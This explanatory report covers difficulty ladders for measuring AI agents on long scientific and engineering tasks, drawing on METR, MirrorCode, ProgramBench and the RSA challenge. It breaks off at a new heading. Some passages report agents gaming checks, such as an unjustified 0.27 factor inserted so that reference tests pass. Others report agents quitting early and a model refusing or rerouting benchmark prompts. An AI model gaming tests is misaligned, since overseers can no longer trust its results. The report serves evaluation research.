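# Measuring AI agents on long scientific engineering tasks with ladders of increasing difficulty

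## What a difficulty ladder is and what it measures

A difficulty ladder is a series of problems ordered from easy to far beyond what current AI agents can do. Researchers use ladders to track how large a piece of work an agent can finish on its own. Each level, called a rung, has one or more problems of about equal difficulty. The evaluator runs an agent on the rungs, notes where it begins to fail, and repeats the test when a new agent comes out.

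The need for ladders is recent. For years, a good test of an AI system was a fixed set of written questions that were easy to mark and that a human expert could answer in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls such tests obsolete because the best systems now pass nearly all of them. Agents also work for hours or days at a stretch on jobs such as writing a simulation program and checking that its physics is right.

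### One run, from start to stop

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes one such job. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted a new Boltzmann solver. This is a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, by solving coupled equations for how photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter evolved in the early universe. The new solver had to match the output of CLASS, one of several good solvers cosmologists already have. It also had to be differentiable, meaning that it can compute how its predictions change when an input changes, which makes fitting a theory to data much faster. Expert groups had typically spent months to years on differentiable solvers with only part of CLASS's features.

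The model in this case was Claude Opus 4.6. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and evaluators usually set its compute budget in tokens. To compile a program or run a test, a model needs a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software that passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output, manages the model's memory and determines when the work ends. Here the scaffold was Claude Code. A model that works in such a loop is an agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) represents the loop as a trajectory, an ordered list of steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, each consisting of a thought, an action and the resulting observation.

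Several days of commands and error messages far exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Mishra-Sharma therefore had the agent keep a progress file with the current state of the work, accuracy figures and failed approaches. Without the record of failures, the agent would repeat them in later sessions.

A run is one attempt at one instance, from start to stop. Models sometimes quit a long task early, so Mishra-Sharma recommends a small addition to the scaffold that sends the agent back to work when it declares itself finished, for up to 20 rounds in the example given. The same model may fail without that addition and succeed with it. This report therefore uses "pipeline" to mean everything that produces a result (model, scaffold, prompts, tools, budget, hardware, task version, grader and human help).

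The grader is the procedure that decides whether the result counts. The Boltzmann solver was judged on its agreement with CLASS, with a target of 0.1 percent on the main outputs, since CLASS and its main rival CAMB typically agree to about that level. After a few days the agent's program agreed with CLASS to better than 1 percent across its various outputs, but in some regimes the match was still too poor for production use. The same run would pass if the standard were 1 percent on the main outputs and fail if it were production accuracy everywhere.

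### What makes a task long, and what makes it scientific engineering

A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can cause errors much later. In the Boltzmann solver, for example, a slightly inaccurate approximation of how the early universe recombined into neutral atoms shifts every later result, and the agent has to trace the discrepancy back through all the steps.

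*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) documents how much time this can take. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised a Claude agent through 57 sessions over 12 working days while it built a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Early on, the agent chose the simpler of two routes through the reference program. That route could not represent an effect that some of the required outputs depend on, and the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients inside it. Each fix improved one output and made another worse. A general prompt to reconsider the design did not help. When Nguyen named the missing physics and proposed a redesign, the agent carried it out in one session, and the errors fell from 8–86 percent to 1–2 percent.

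Length and difficulty are different. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer task may simply contain more work, and that more stages mean more chances for ordinary errors. An agent that gets each stage right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 in a row in about 36 percent of runs ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), even if no stage is harder than the first. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to compute this kind of prediction from short, separate stages, using the same agent configuration, and compare it with actual success on the full task. They call the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success the horizon residual. If the agent in the example finished only 18 percent of its runs, the residual would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the evaluator would know that something besides compounding errors had lowered the success rate, but not what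 it was.

In practice, agents that pass most individual levels still often fail to finish a sequence, because the risk of failure compounds with each level. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), which tests agents on visual puzzles, the model Kimi-k3 had to clear ten levels in order through the graphical interface. It passed 92.6 percent of the levels it reached but cleared all ten in only four of eight attempts.

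In a scientific engineering task, an agent builds a working artefact, such as a solver, a data pipeline or an instrument design, and evaluators check it against data, physical law or a trusted reference program. These checks matter because a solver can run without errors and still give wrong numbers. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that AI-written simulation code failed silently in 42 percent of 134 test cases, and that adding automatic checks cut the figure to 1.5 percent.

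Checking against a reference program has limits too. Nguyen's agent once multiplied a term by 0.27, which brought the error in every test below the permitted level. The factor had no basis in the theory. The tests passed because they compared the agent's program with the reference at only one set of cosmological parameters, and its predictions would have been wrong at any other.

### Why one average is not enough

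Evaluations usually report an agent's ability as the share of a fixed set of tasks it solves. This share has two defects as a measure of growth.

One problem is that scores reach a ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent. The test had saturated, meaning it no longer separated the best models. The small gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 reflects this ceiling and doesn't show how much the models had improved. Even below the ceiling, the meaning of a ten-point gain depends entirely on how many tasks of each difficulty the test includes.

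An average score also doesn't show where the failures are. Two agents may each solve half of a set of tasks, one by solving every small task and no large ones, the other by solving some of each. They have the same score but quite different chances of completing a larger task. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the programming test MirrorCode launched in 2026, the leading model averaged 56 percent, but every model failed the most complex programs.

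To use a difficulty ladder, the evaluator plots success against difficulty and looks for the range where success drops. The bottom rungs confirm that the agent and its tools work at all. The top rungs must be too hard for the agent, because without failures the evaluator cannot put an upper bound on what it can do. Harder levels also help distinguish between agents. In *LongPuzzleBench*, six agents that could write and run code all solved every level of the easiest tier, but their scores on the hard tier ranged from 56.8 to 90 percent. Tests built this way are still a minority. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that most agent benchmarks report success rates, while fewer vary task length in a controlled way.

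### Three ways to build one

A growing-size ladder takes one problem and enlarges it. In *Agentick* (2026), a suite of 37 small decision-making tasks, a generator produces fresh instances at four levels by enlarging the grid, adding obstacles or lengthening the task. Mean success over four representative agents fell from 54.8 percent at the easy level to 33.4, 21.5 and 17.3 percent at the expert level. MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, is a looser example. Every task is to rebuild an existing program without its source code and match its output exactly, and the 25 target programs are grouped by size. Because the subject stays the same, the rungs of a growing-size ladder are easy to compare, but they cover only one kind of problem. The ladder can also mislead, because an agent that finds a general method on a low rung may clear many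 higher ones with the same program and more machine time.

A human-time ladder orders different tasks by how long they take a skilled person without AI. The best-known example is METR's test. According to Lee, METR hired programmers and timed them, and the tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR uses the results to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the human time of tasks the agent completes at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. A human-time ladder can measure unrelated tasks in a common unit, hours, which a growing-size ladder cannot do. But tasks that are quick for a person may be hard for an agent, and slow ones may be easy, so agents seldom succeed at every task up to a certain length and fail at all longer ones.

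A milestone ladder divides one long task into stages and records how far the agent gets, so even a failed run yields information. For a Boltzmann solver, the stages might be the recombination history, then the equations for small density ripples, then the final spectra. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses this approach, giving partial credit on long tasks in a computer terminal. But later stages depend on earlier ones, so an agent stuck at stage three never gets to attempt stage seven, even though a late stage may be easier than an early one.

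People who train models use "ladder", or "scaling ladder", in an older sense, for a series of models of increasing size that are all tested on the same tasks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses the scores of 16 small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

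### The RSA numbers

The clearest growing-size ladder predates AI agents. In March 1991 the encryption company RSA Data Security, whose product's security depended on large numbers being hard to factor, published a list of such numbers and offered cash to anyone who could split them into their prime factors. *RSA factoring challenge* (Kaliski, 1991), the announcement, resembles in places a specification for a modern ladder. The shortest numbers had 100 digits, well within the methods of the day. Arbitrary numbers of 200 digits were out of reach, and the list went up to 500 digits, in steps of ten according to MathWorld. One stated purpose was to "track" the state of the art. The top prize each quarter went to the smallest number newly factored, to keep attention on the limit of what people could factor. Grading was easy because anyone could multiply the two primes and compare the result with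 the listed number.

RSA-100 was factored within two weeks. Different teams factored the 200-digit number in 2005 and the 250-digit number in February 2020, but RSA-260 was not factored until 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reported the factors of a 270-digit number, found with the help of Claude. RSA-280 had still not been factored in November 2026. The ladder has stayed useful for 35 years because its designers put most of the rungs far above what they could then reach.

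A list of first successes also leaves out why each one came when it did and what produced it. The RSA numbers were not factored strictly in order of size. RSA-150 was not factored until 2004, after three larger numbers, because the company had withdrawn it from the contest. The date of a success depends partly on whether anyone was willing to pay for the attempt. The methods and tools also changed over time. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises the technical account of the RSA-260 result by Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition. Lu used a known algorithm, moved the heavy computation to graphics processors, and had AI coding agents help to write and tune the code. Because the result depended on people, agents, software and a great deal of hardware, it would be a mistake to chart it as the ability of the agent alone.

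### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that this run succeeded. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. One run is enough to show that an agent can do the task, provided the grader is sound and the agent did not already know the answer. Epoch AI warns that the agent may have known it, since models have probably seen the source code of open programs like gotree during training.

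Showing that an agent reaches a rung reliably requires repeated runs with an unchanged pipeline, preferably on several instances. A few runs can mislead, because an agent that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing three out of three. The Boltzmann solver was a single project that a person checked on occasionally, so it doesn't show how often the same setup would work again.

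Claims about how fast agents are improving are the hardest to support. They require testing agents from different dates on the same rungs, with pipelines similar enough that the model accounts for the difference in results, and a unit of difficulty that meaningfully measures the distance between rungs. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the MirrorCode team as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The increase from that estimate to 56 percent at launch is good evidence of improvement, but it does not yet give a rate, because a 26-point gain in average score can't be converted into an increase in difficulty per year. The RSA numbers have a unit of difficulty, digits, but still show no steady rate, because nobody factored a new one between February 2020 and September 2026, and then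 three were factored in ten weeks.

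## Choosing the problem and building the rungs

Much of what a ladder can show, including whether it can yield a rate of progress, depends on decisions its builder makes before the first run. The builder picks a family of problems, chooses the quantity that grows from rung to rung, and checks that the agent gets enough information to solve every instance. The builder then sets the bottom and top rungs, the spacing between rungs, and the number of instances on each, and keeps some instances secret.

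### A family of problems that can grow

In a suitable family of problems, a large instance is the same kind of job as a small one, and one grader can mark both. Rebuilding an existing program fits this description. Whether the target is a calendar utility or an interpreter for a whole programming language, the agent writes code, and the grader compares the copy's output with the original's on the same inputs. Designing optical instruments is a poor fit. A space telescope, unlike a magnifying glass, has to survive a rocket launch and hold its shape in the cold, and no single grader can mark both designs.

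The family also has to supply enough instances. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 programs from GitHub, ranging from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. Its method needs only a repository that produces a runnable program, so adding more is easy.

The task must also be one that the models will attempt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench this happened every time, so a score reported for Fable 5 may be Opus 4.8's. A builder can catch this by trying a few instances on each company's models before making the rest.

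### How MirrorCode works

The 25 target programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software. The agent can run the original program with any input but can't read its code. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access.

Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and a run counts as a success only if the new program passes all of them. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden from the agent. If the agent could see them all, it could store the right answers in a table and skip writing the program. The agent can check its work against the visible tests any number of times without ending the run. For the final score, Epoch AI moves the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new program can't call it.

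Ten of the 25 target programs are Small, and the other fifteen are Medium or Large. Epoch AI has published 22 of them, each as a task in six programming languages, which makes 132 public task instances. The remaining three programs, one of each size, are private. Hidden tests catch an agent that memorises answers during a run, while the private programs help if the public tasks later end up in a model's training data. Epoch AI has a separate memorisation screen for the risk that a model already knows the original code.

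MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. One of its largest runs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, while many programming tests limit a run to between $1 and $10 of model use, even for work that would take a person weeks.

The best-known result is still the 14-hour, $251 rebuild of gotree, a toolkit with more than 40 commands, but strictly speaking the run failed. According to a footnote by Epoch AI, the best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers the rebuild near-perfect, which seems fair, but if a ladder's builder requires every test to pass, some excellent work will probably score zero.

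Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56 percent. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 followed with 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32 percent. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, and even failed attempts typically passed at least 90 percent of the tests.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the Small bucket. It uses the fifteen larger programs, each in two languages (generally Go, which is common, and Ada, which is much rarer), with three runs per task, or 90 runs per model. Each run is limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The launch scores came from a different configuration, so they aren't directly comparable with the current ones.

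### Choosing the quantity that grows

The quantity that grows from rung to rung should be easy to set, countable without argument, and tied to difficulty, so that raising it makes the task harder. Lines of code only partly meet this standard. Yang and colleagues found that the AI-written programs that passed at least 75 percent of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the originals. Some of the difference is missing features, and some may come from the programming language, since the agents often wrote in Python. A 16,000-line original therefore doesn't necessarily require 16,000 lines of work. Epoch AI sorts programs into three broad buckets, which avoids false precision but doesn't measure the distance between rungs.

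Model size is easier to count. OpenRSI, a research community that builds tests of AI agents doing AI research, has a preview task called Marin-Scaling-Ladder that uses models of six sizes. The agent designs an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and OpenRSI scores how much it improves on AdamH, an existing optimizer.

| Rung | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
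|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 550 million | 2.9 billion | 17.6 |
| E1 | 837 million | 3.6 billion | 27.6 |
| E2 | 998 million | 5.0 billion | 31.0 |
| E3 | 1.385 billion | 10.6 billion | 302.5 |
| E4 | 1.935 billion | 14.8 billion | 286.2 |
| E5 | 2.545 billion | 18.6 billion | 2,932.1 |

From the bottom rung to the top, the number of parameters grows 4.6 times, the training data 6.4 times and the machine time 167 times, so anyone describing the ladder's height has to specify which measure they mean. The order of the rungs also depends on the measure, since E4 is a larger model than E3 but takes slightly less machine time.

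The agent's own work hardly grows with model size, because an optimizer for a large model need not be a longer program than one for a small model, but testing it takes more compute. OpenRSI lists 18,432 GPU-hours for a whole run, enough to train about a thousand models at E0 but only six at E5. An agent therefore has to find ideas on small models that still help on larger ones. That is a real research skill, but reaching E5 doesn't mean that the agent completed a piece of work 4.6 times as large.

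Number size is the clearest case, since a builder can add digits without extra work. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* uses it in an open research problem. The agent must write a program that factors a semiprime, the product of two primes, faster than any known method for ordinary computers. The agent may choose the rough size of the primes, up to about 3,000 binary digits. The grader then runs the program on up to 20 new numbers, for at most 30 minutes in total.

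For each correct answer, the grader estimates how long the best known method would have needed and divides that by the time the program took. The program passes if this ratio exceeds a cutoff on any one number:

$16 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 = 160{,}000$

The 16 is there because the program may use several processor cores, while the estimate assumes one. The 10 covers errors in the estimate, including differences between machines. The remaining 1,000 is the improvement Epoch AI wants to see.

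This rules out easy wins on small numbers. If the known method takes five seconds to factor a number, the new program would have to finish in about 31 microseconds, less time than Python takes to start. A program that spends its whole 30 minutes on one number would have to choose one that would take the known method about nine years.

Epoch AI still lists the problem as unsolved, and nobody knows whether a method that fast exists. The problem is closer to a single very high rung than to a ladder. A builder could add lower rungs by replacing the factor of 1,000 with 10 and then 100, which would give cutoffs of 1,600 and 16,000. A factor of 1 would be risky, because extra cores and a bad estimate could produce a ratio of 160 by themselves.

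### Checking that every rung is solvable

The material an agent receives may not be enough to work out everything the original program does, even though the program's existence proves that someone could write it. Scientific tasks can have the same problem. If a reference solver assumes a certain neutrino mass and the task description leaves it out, an agent with correct physics could still miss a 0.1 percent target.

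ProgramBench shows how much trouble this can cause. Its task is almost the same as MirrorCode's, but when Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, none passed every test on any of the 200 programs, including the one with 212 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs. The following month, the same model led MirrorCode with 56 percent.

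One obvious possible explanation is the budget. ProgramBench stops a run after six hours or 1,000 steps, which would have cut off the 14-hour gotree run. But in 98.1 percent of runs, the agents chose to submit their work before reaching either limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That is probably true, but the agents may still have stopped before doing all they could. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, about one sixty-sixth of the cost of gotree. GPT 5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands, having written nearly all its code in one go.

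A more likely reason is feedback. In MirrorCode, the agent can see about two thirds of the tests and keep fixing its program until they pass. In ProgramBench, it sees none, so unless it writes good tests of its own, it may not know that its work is unfinished. Feedback matters a great deal when one mistake fails the whole run. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If an agent had a 99 percent chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 runs. At 99.9 percent, it would do so in 46 percent of runs. Real tests aren't independent, since one bug often breaks many of them, but fixing the last few errors still makes a large difference to the chance of passing, and those errors are the hardest to find without feedback.

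The tests may also be unfair. An AI agent wrote them with the source code in front of it, and kept adding tests to reach as many lines of that code as possible. Suppose a program prints an extra warning when a file has exactly 4,096 records. Someone reading the code would see this at once, while someone who could only run the program might never come across it. Yang and colleagues reply that the agent being tested can always run the same command and see the result, and that their audit found no tests using options missing from the documentation. But an agent that can check any case may still have no way of knowing which cases to check.

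Vetto, a company, audited the released dataset and found problems with duplicate tests, the task environment and fairness. Its *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 replacement tasks. Vetto makes tasks of this kind, so it has some interest in finding faults. Its new process removes duplicate tests and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Duplicates don't change whether a program passes every test, but they distort partial scores, because a feature tested ten times counts ten times as much as one tested once.

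On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, Lieret (2026), one of its two lead authors, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at its two highest reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. At least one task was therefore solvable all along. Lieret also found GPT-5.5 clearly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure, whereas Opus 4.7 led by 12 points on MirrorCode, another ladder with nearly the same task.

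On this evidence, feedback and effort probably explain most of the gap, and unfair tests explain some unknown part of it. Rerunning ProgramBench with two thirds of the tests visible and everything else unchanged would test this directly.

A builder can check the hidden tests one by one, looking for the sentence in the documentation, or the visible example, that would lead an agent to the tested behaviour. The builder should remove any test that has neither. On the highest rungs, where no person has time to attempt the whole task, the builder can construct the problem from a known answer, as RSA Data Security did by multiplying two primes, or assemble large instances from smaller pieces that people have already solved.

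### The bottom, the top and the steps between

The bottom rung should be easy enough for old models. If every model fails everything, as in the first ProgramBench results, the evaluator can't tell a very hard test from a broken one. Easy rungs also let evaluators compare models from different years. Epoch AI leaves the Small programs off its leaderboard to save money. An older model that can only manage simple programs would score close to zero on the rest, and so would a model half as good.

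The ladder needs rungs well above what any current agent can do. How far above depends on how long the ladder should last. Suppose the best agent succeeds half the time at size 16, and that this size doubles every six months. If the top rung is size 128, which is three doublings higher, the best agent will succeed on it half the time after about 18 months. Each extra doubling adds another six months. Progress may be faster than assumed, so it makes sense to prepare a few more rungs than seem necessary.

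Task size should usually grow by a constant factor from rung to rung, because going from 64 to 128 units doubles a task just as going from 1 to 2 does. Equal steps of 16 would crowd most of the rungs near the top and leave a 17-fold jump at the bottom, from 1 to 17. Doubling is a reasonable default. A factor of ten needs fewer rungs but locates an agent's limit only to within a factor of ten. A factor of about 1.4 splits each doubling in two, which locates the limit more precisely but needs nearly twice as many rungs.

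It matters what the factor applies to, however. The ten-digit steps between the RSA numbers, for instance, aren't even in difficulty. For large numbers, the best general factoring method is the number field sieve, and its running time grows roughly as

$\exp\left((64/9)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$

where $N$ is the number to factor. By this formula, going from 100 to 110 digits multiplies the work by about five, while going from 250 to 260 multiplies it by only 2.6. Doubling the number of digits would be far too coarse, since a 250-digit number takes about two million times as much work as a 125-digit one. Where a builder has a formula like this, it is better to space the rungs by estimated work than by the size of the input.

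### An example with eight rungs

Suppose the task is to write a program that simulates a chemical plant. The agent gets a description of the plant and has to predict the flow, temperature and composition in every pipe. The grader compares the results with those of a trusted simulator. The eight rungs can be plants with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 units, where a unit is a piece of equipment such as a reactor, distillation column or heat exchanger. Only units with different equations count, because otherwise an agent could write one heat exchanger routine and use it 128 times.

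Each rung needs several plants, because any single one may be unusually easy or hard. It also needs repeated runs, because an agent may solve the same plant on one attempt and fail on the next. If a rung has $k$ plants with $r$ runs each, the standard error of its success rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(v + \frac{p(1-p) - v}{r}\right)}$

Here $p$ is the average success rate and $v$ is the variance in success rate between plants. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.125, half its maximum possible value. With 24 runs in total, running four plants six times each gives a standard error of 19 percentage points, running eight plants three times each gives 14, and running 24 plants once each gives 10.

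New plants are therefore more useful than repeated runs, but someone has to build and check them. Eight per rung, or 64 in all, is a fair compromise. The builder might publish six per rung and keep two secret. Two plants are too few to judge a single rung, but the 16 secret plants together can show whether agents do suspiciously better on the public ones. MirrorCode's leaderboard also has fewer independent tests than runs. Its 90 runs per model cover only 15 programs, and rebuilding gotree in Ada is hardly independent of rebuilding it in Go.

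The evaluator can then run the agent once on each plant and add two more runs per plant only on rungs where the agent passed some plants and failed others. The table shows an example with invented results.

| Units | Plants | First runs | Passed | Extra runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
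| 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 128 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **64** | **58** | | **48** | **106** |

The top rung gets only two runs because of its cost. If the price of a run grows in proportion to the size of the plant, eight runs at 128 units would cost slightly more than the first runs on all seven lower rungs combined. Failing both runs is weak evidence about that rung, though two successes would be surprising enough to follow up. Even eight failures out of eight, as at 64 units, are consistent with a true success rate of up to 31 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent can't do a rung needs more than eight runs.

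### More work or a new obstacle

A ladder can meet all these conditions and still have a serious fault if its higher rungs only add more of the same kind of work. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raises this objection to MirrorCode, arguing that most of the target programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time, with little overall design to get right. This description fits a toolkit with 40 commands, such as gotree, fairly well, but it fits an interpreter less well because an interpreter's parts depend heavily on one another.

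Real engineering involves a lot of routine work, so an agent that can do two weeks of it without losing track is useful. But success on a longer routine job isn't evidence that the agent could do a harder one.

If the units in the chemical plant form a straight line, the program can calculate the first, pass the result to the second and carry on to the end. A line of 128 units takes more steps than a line of four but is no harder in principle. If a pipe carries leftover material from the last unit back to the first, the first unit's input depends on the last unit's output, so the program has to guess a value, run through the whole plant and repeat until the numbers settle. With several overlapping loops they may never settle, in which case the agent needs a better method.

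The easiest way to test whether a higher rung poses a new problem is to take the program that the agent wrote for a lower rung and run it on the higher one. If the program passes unchanged, the higher rung added only more input.

The evaluator can also check whether ordinary errors explain the results, as in Peng and colleagues' horizon residual. In the table, the agent succeeds half the time at 16 units. If each unit carries the same independent risk of a mistake, the agent gets each one right about 95.8 percent of the time and should succeed in 25 percent of runs at 32 units and 6 percent at 64. The invented results, two successes in eight runs at 32 units and none in eight at 64, fit this well, so they don't point to a new obstacle. If the agent had failed all 24 runs at 32 units, volume would be a poor explanation, because an agent with a 25 percent success rate would do that only about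 one time in a thousand.

To identify the obstacle behind a bad fit, the builder can vary size and structure separately, using plants of 8 and 32 units, each in one version with loops and one without. An agent that handles 32 units in a line but fails on 8 with loops has trouble with loops. A hint can also help identify the obstacle. Nguyen's agent succeeded soon after Nguyen named the missing physics, which is strong evidence that the obstacle was a missing idea and not the amount of work.

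Extra budget gives a weaker signal. According to an Epoch AI announcement quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was still making progress on MirrorCode's harder tasks when its tokens ran out. Epoch AI thought that with more tokens the model could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language and the hardest task in the announcement. Steady progress suggests that the agent was not yet stuck. But an agent tends to pass the easy tests first, so its score can keep rising for a long time before it reaches the part it can't do.

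## Rating how hard each rung is

An evaluator needs a number for the difficulty of each rung to measure how fast agents are climbing a ladder. The evaluator can time skilled people on the task, ask experts or an AI model how long it would take, count something such as lines of code, or infer the difficulty from which agents fail. These methods often give different ratings, and all are least reliable on the top rungs.

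### Timing skilled people

The most direct method is to pay people to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR did this, using more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For all but the shortest tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others.

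A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours, while the ordinary average is five. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts the agents' success better.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in 6 and 10 hours, and the other three give up after 12. The geometric mean of the successful times is 7.7 hours, although most of the group needed more than 12. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. But a failure doesn't always mean that the task was too long. METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to quit early and earn money on easier tasks, and some lacked the right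 expertise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the agents' estimated time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Whose time is measured matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and AI models failed it in all 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' did. "Human time" in METR's results therefore means the time of a skilled newcomer. A builder who doesn't specify whose time it is could misplace a rung by about four doublings ($\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$).

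When few people are likely to finish a task, the builder can set a fixed time and measure the result. METR does this for a group of machine-learning research tasks. People had eight hours to score as high as they could, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. This gives the rung a definite human time even if nobody completes the task.

### How little is measured at the top

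METR's original suite had measured human times for 148 of its 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the rest. The tasks without measured times are mostly the longest ones. According to METR, its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five of those 31 have measured times. The previous version had 14 tasks that long, six of them with measured times, so the update more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times. The update also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks.

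In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives these guessed times as one reason not to take METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the suite had few tasks that the model couldn't do.

METR published a newer suite in November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones, so the ratings for the hardest tasks in the new suite probably depend on estimates too.

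The 2 to 17 weeks that Epoch AI gives for rebuilding gotree is an estimate too, since nobody has timed an engineer on the job. The top of that range is 8.5 times the bottom, or about three doublings:

$\log_2(17/2) = \log_2 8.5 \approx 3.1$

On a ladder with rungs at 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, gotree could belong on any of the four. A builder who has to choose one value can use the geometric mean, about 5.8 weeks, with an error of one and a half doublings either way. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, three doublings take about 13 months, so two evaluators who used opposite ends of the range could disagree by more than a year about when agents became able to do tasks of a given size.

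The cost explains why nobody has timed a person doing the job. The job would take 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, so timing one person would cost between about $11,000 and $98,000, far more than it cost to run the agent.

### Asking experts

The best check on expert estimates comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that annotators sorted by how long they expected each fix to take. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six of them. Four fixes in the "under 15 minutes" group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two in the "one to four hours" group took between two and three hours, as expected. The annotators assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, so part of the error on short tasks comes from the contractors being less familiar with it.

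This kind of error can change the apparent rate of progress. If easy tasks are rated easier than they are, older models, which can do only easy tasks, look weaker than they were, and progress since then looks faster. On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think underestimating the difficulty of the easy tasks may explain the difference.

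The same bias appears in ordinary software work. According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), in almost all company records of small jobs, people underestimate the shorter ones and overestimate the longer ones. They also favour round numbers. If this holds for jobs that take weeks, a ladder based on expert estimates will overstate the distance between its bottom and top rungs, and therefore overstate progress.

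### Asking a model

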